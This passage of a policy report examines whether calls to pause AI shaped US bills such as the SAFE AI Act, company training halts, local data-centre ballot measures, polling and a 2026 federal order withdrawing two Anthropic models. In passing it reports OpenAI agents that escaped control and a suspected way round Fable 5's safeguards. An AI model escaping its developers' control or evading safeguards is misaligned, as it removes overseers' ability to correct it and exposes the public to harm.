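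Congress may come closer to adopting one of the calls. In early December it had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would give CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, the power to limit how fast a company's models gain ability, or what goes into developing them, and to require that people keep a meaningful role in the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally. Most of this would begin only 18 months after the bill passed, though the commerce secretary would get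 emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

The draft is the only bipartisan bill of the three, with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She has gone further than her party's leaders but does not back a general pause. The centre that would apply these limits gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. It would need far more money and staff to apply them.

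The SAFE draft came out in the same week as Amodei's second essay, so that essay is very unlikely to have inspired it. His September essay and the staff letter of July may have. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* said a safety law had also become more likely because of the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern about security and the economy.

### Whether the companies stopped because of the calls

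No major developer stopped training after the 2023 letter or the 2025 Statement, despite their tens of thousands of signatures. OpenAI's halts in 2026 mostly came within weeks of a single incident. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that the September pause followed one. This comparison is the best available evidence on whether the calls changed company conduct, and it suggests that incidents had more effect.

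Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei said no incident had prompted, is harder to explain this way. It may be the first time a leading developer has postponed a training run because of an argument. But the argument was largely his own, and in making it he relied on what Anthropic had seen its models do in research.

The open letter from AI company staff is more likely than the public campaigns to have influenced company conduct. Amodei echoed its title in his first essay on pacing, just over six weeks later. Employees also have leverage that other signatories lack, because companies compete to hire them. But the staff published their letter less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the incident may also have prompted the letter.

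The campaigners may have had an undocumented influence on how OpenAI responded to its escaped agents, by making a pause a familiar idea and helping journalists know what to ask. This is plausible, but engineers usually switch off a machine when they find a dangerous fault, whether or not anyone has campaigned for a pause.

The table places the main calls on the scale set out above. S. 4214 is the data-centre bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026.

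| Call | Cited in an official text | Credited by an official | Partly adopted in binding law | Development stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Yes: letter from members of the European Parliament; S. 4214 | Yes, by Tudorache, as one signal among others | Similar rules exist in the EU, but the cause is unproven; no pause | No |
| Yudkowsky's essay, 2023 | None known | No; a reporter raised it at the White House | No | No |
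| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Yes: Sunak's speech | None known | It proposed no rule | It did not ask for this |
| PauseAI and ControlAI, from 2023 | Debates and a private member's bill, but no government text known | None known | No | No |
| 2025 Statement | Yes: S. 4214 | None known | No | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | None known | None known | No | No |
| Staff letter and Amodei's essays, 2026 | Burnham's office cites talks with Amodei, not the essays | In part, by Burnham | No; the SAFE draft would allow limits on pace | Briefly, by Anthropic's own choice |

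### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026, voters imposed binding halts on data centres, though not on AI development itself. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that communities in ten states voted on 41 local data centre measures on 3 November and favoured new limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a slightly higher count from a consultancy, which found 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

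No state held a vote on banning data centers, though some headlines presented these votes as a popular moratorium on AI. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) said that all ten states had "voted to ban them", but by the magazine's own account at least six localities banned construction outright. Voters in Kansas adopted one of the strictest measures, a ten-year local ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can lift it. Many measures were much milder, applying only above a certain size or for as little as 180 days.

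Opposition to data centres was almost entirely about local issues rather than what the computers would do. Voters worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Keith Durkin, who directs a civics institute at Ohio Northern University, found the same concern about bills and the power grid in cities, suburbs and farming areas. The National Law Review also listed water, noise and land use. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Opponents of an xAI site in Memphis had campaigned mainly against air pollution in Black neighbourhoods.

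The limits would not prevent frontier training either. The commonest cap was 25 megawatts, enough for very roughly 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the chip speed that MIRI assumes, a site that size would reach the EU's threshold in about a week:

10^25 ÷ (1.6 × 10^19 operations per second) ≈ 625,000 seconds

A training run as large as Grok-3's would take nearly eleven months there, so developers want bigger sites, but they can build them in another county. If enough places refuse, construction will slow, which will benefit companies that already own large sites.

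The votes could still lead to a real pause. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, and a statewide halt in Texas would matter far more than one in Joliet, Illinois. Sanders's bill already tries to combine opposition to data centres with the call for an AI pause. But voters who only want lower electricity bills have no reason to oppose a data centre whose developer builds its own power plant.

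### Public opinion

The calls might have changed public opinion even if they had little direct effect on law. Polls are a poor test of this because the questions kept changing. Support seems to rise from about 60% in YouGov's 2023 polls to 69% in FLI's February 2026 poll, but YouGov asked about a pause and FLI about a ban on superintelligence. The figures are better evidence of a stable majority for caution than of a trend.

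The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI's growing role in daily life. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The warnings of spring 2023 may have alarmed people, but a simpler explanation is that tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT in those months. If warnings alone could raise concern, two more years of them should have pushed the figure higher, but it was still about half in 2025.

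AI seems to have become more important to voters since then. Mother Jones reported that in a national poll taken the day after the midterms, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. The poll combined the two subjects, so it can't show how many people were thinking of their electricity bill. In Transformer's own poll, which Hashim and colleagues mention, voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

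The calls' effect on attention is easy to document. Within two days of Yudkowsky's essay, a reporter asked the White House about human extinction, and within three weeks legislators in Brussels were responding to FLI. Many of the 2023 signatories had wanted to get people talking about the subject. Three years later, though, Burnham was relying on government scientists and company executives for information, and the letters were no longer prominent.

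### Whether any government has stopped frontier training

No country appears to have a binding pause or ban on training frontier models. The US government came closest to imposing one, by accident, on 12 June 2026. Citing national security, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

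Anthropic switched the models off for every customer but kept its older models available. According to Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible way round the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*).

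Ten days after Trump signed an order that made safety reviews voluntary, the US government made a company withdraw its two best models for 18 days. It used export law, which was not written with a pause in mind, and officials did not cite any of the campaigners. The government did not restrict training, though by shutting out foreign staff it may have slowed research that depended on the two models. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can similarly require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk. In both cases officials can act once a model exists, and the developer can continue training the next one.
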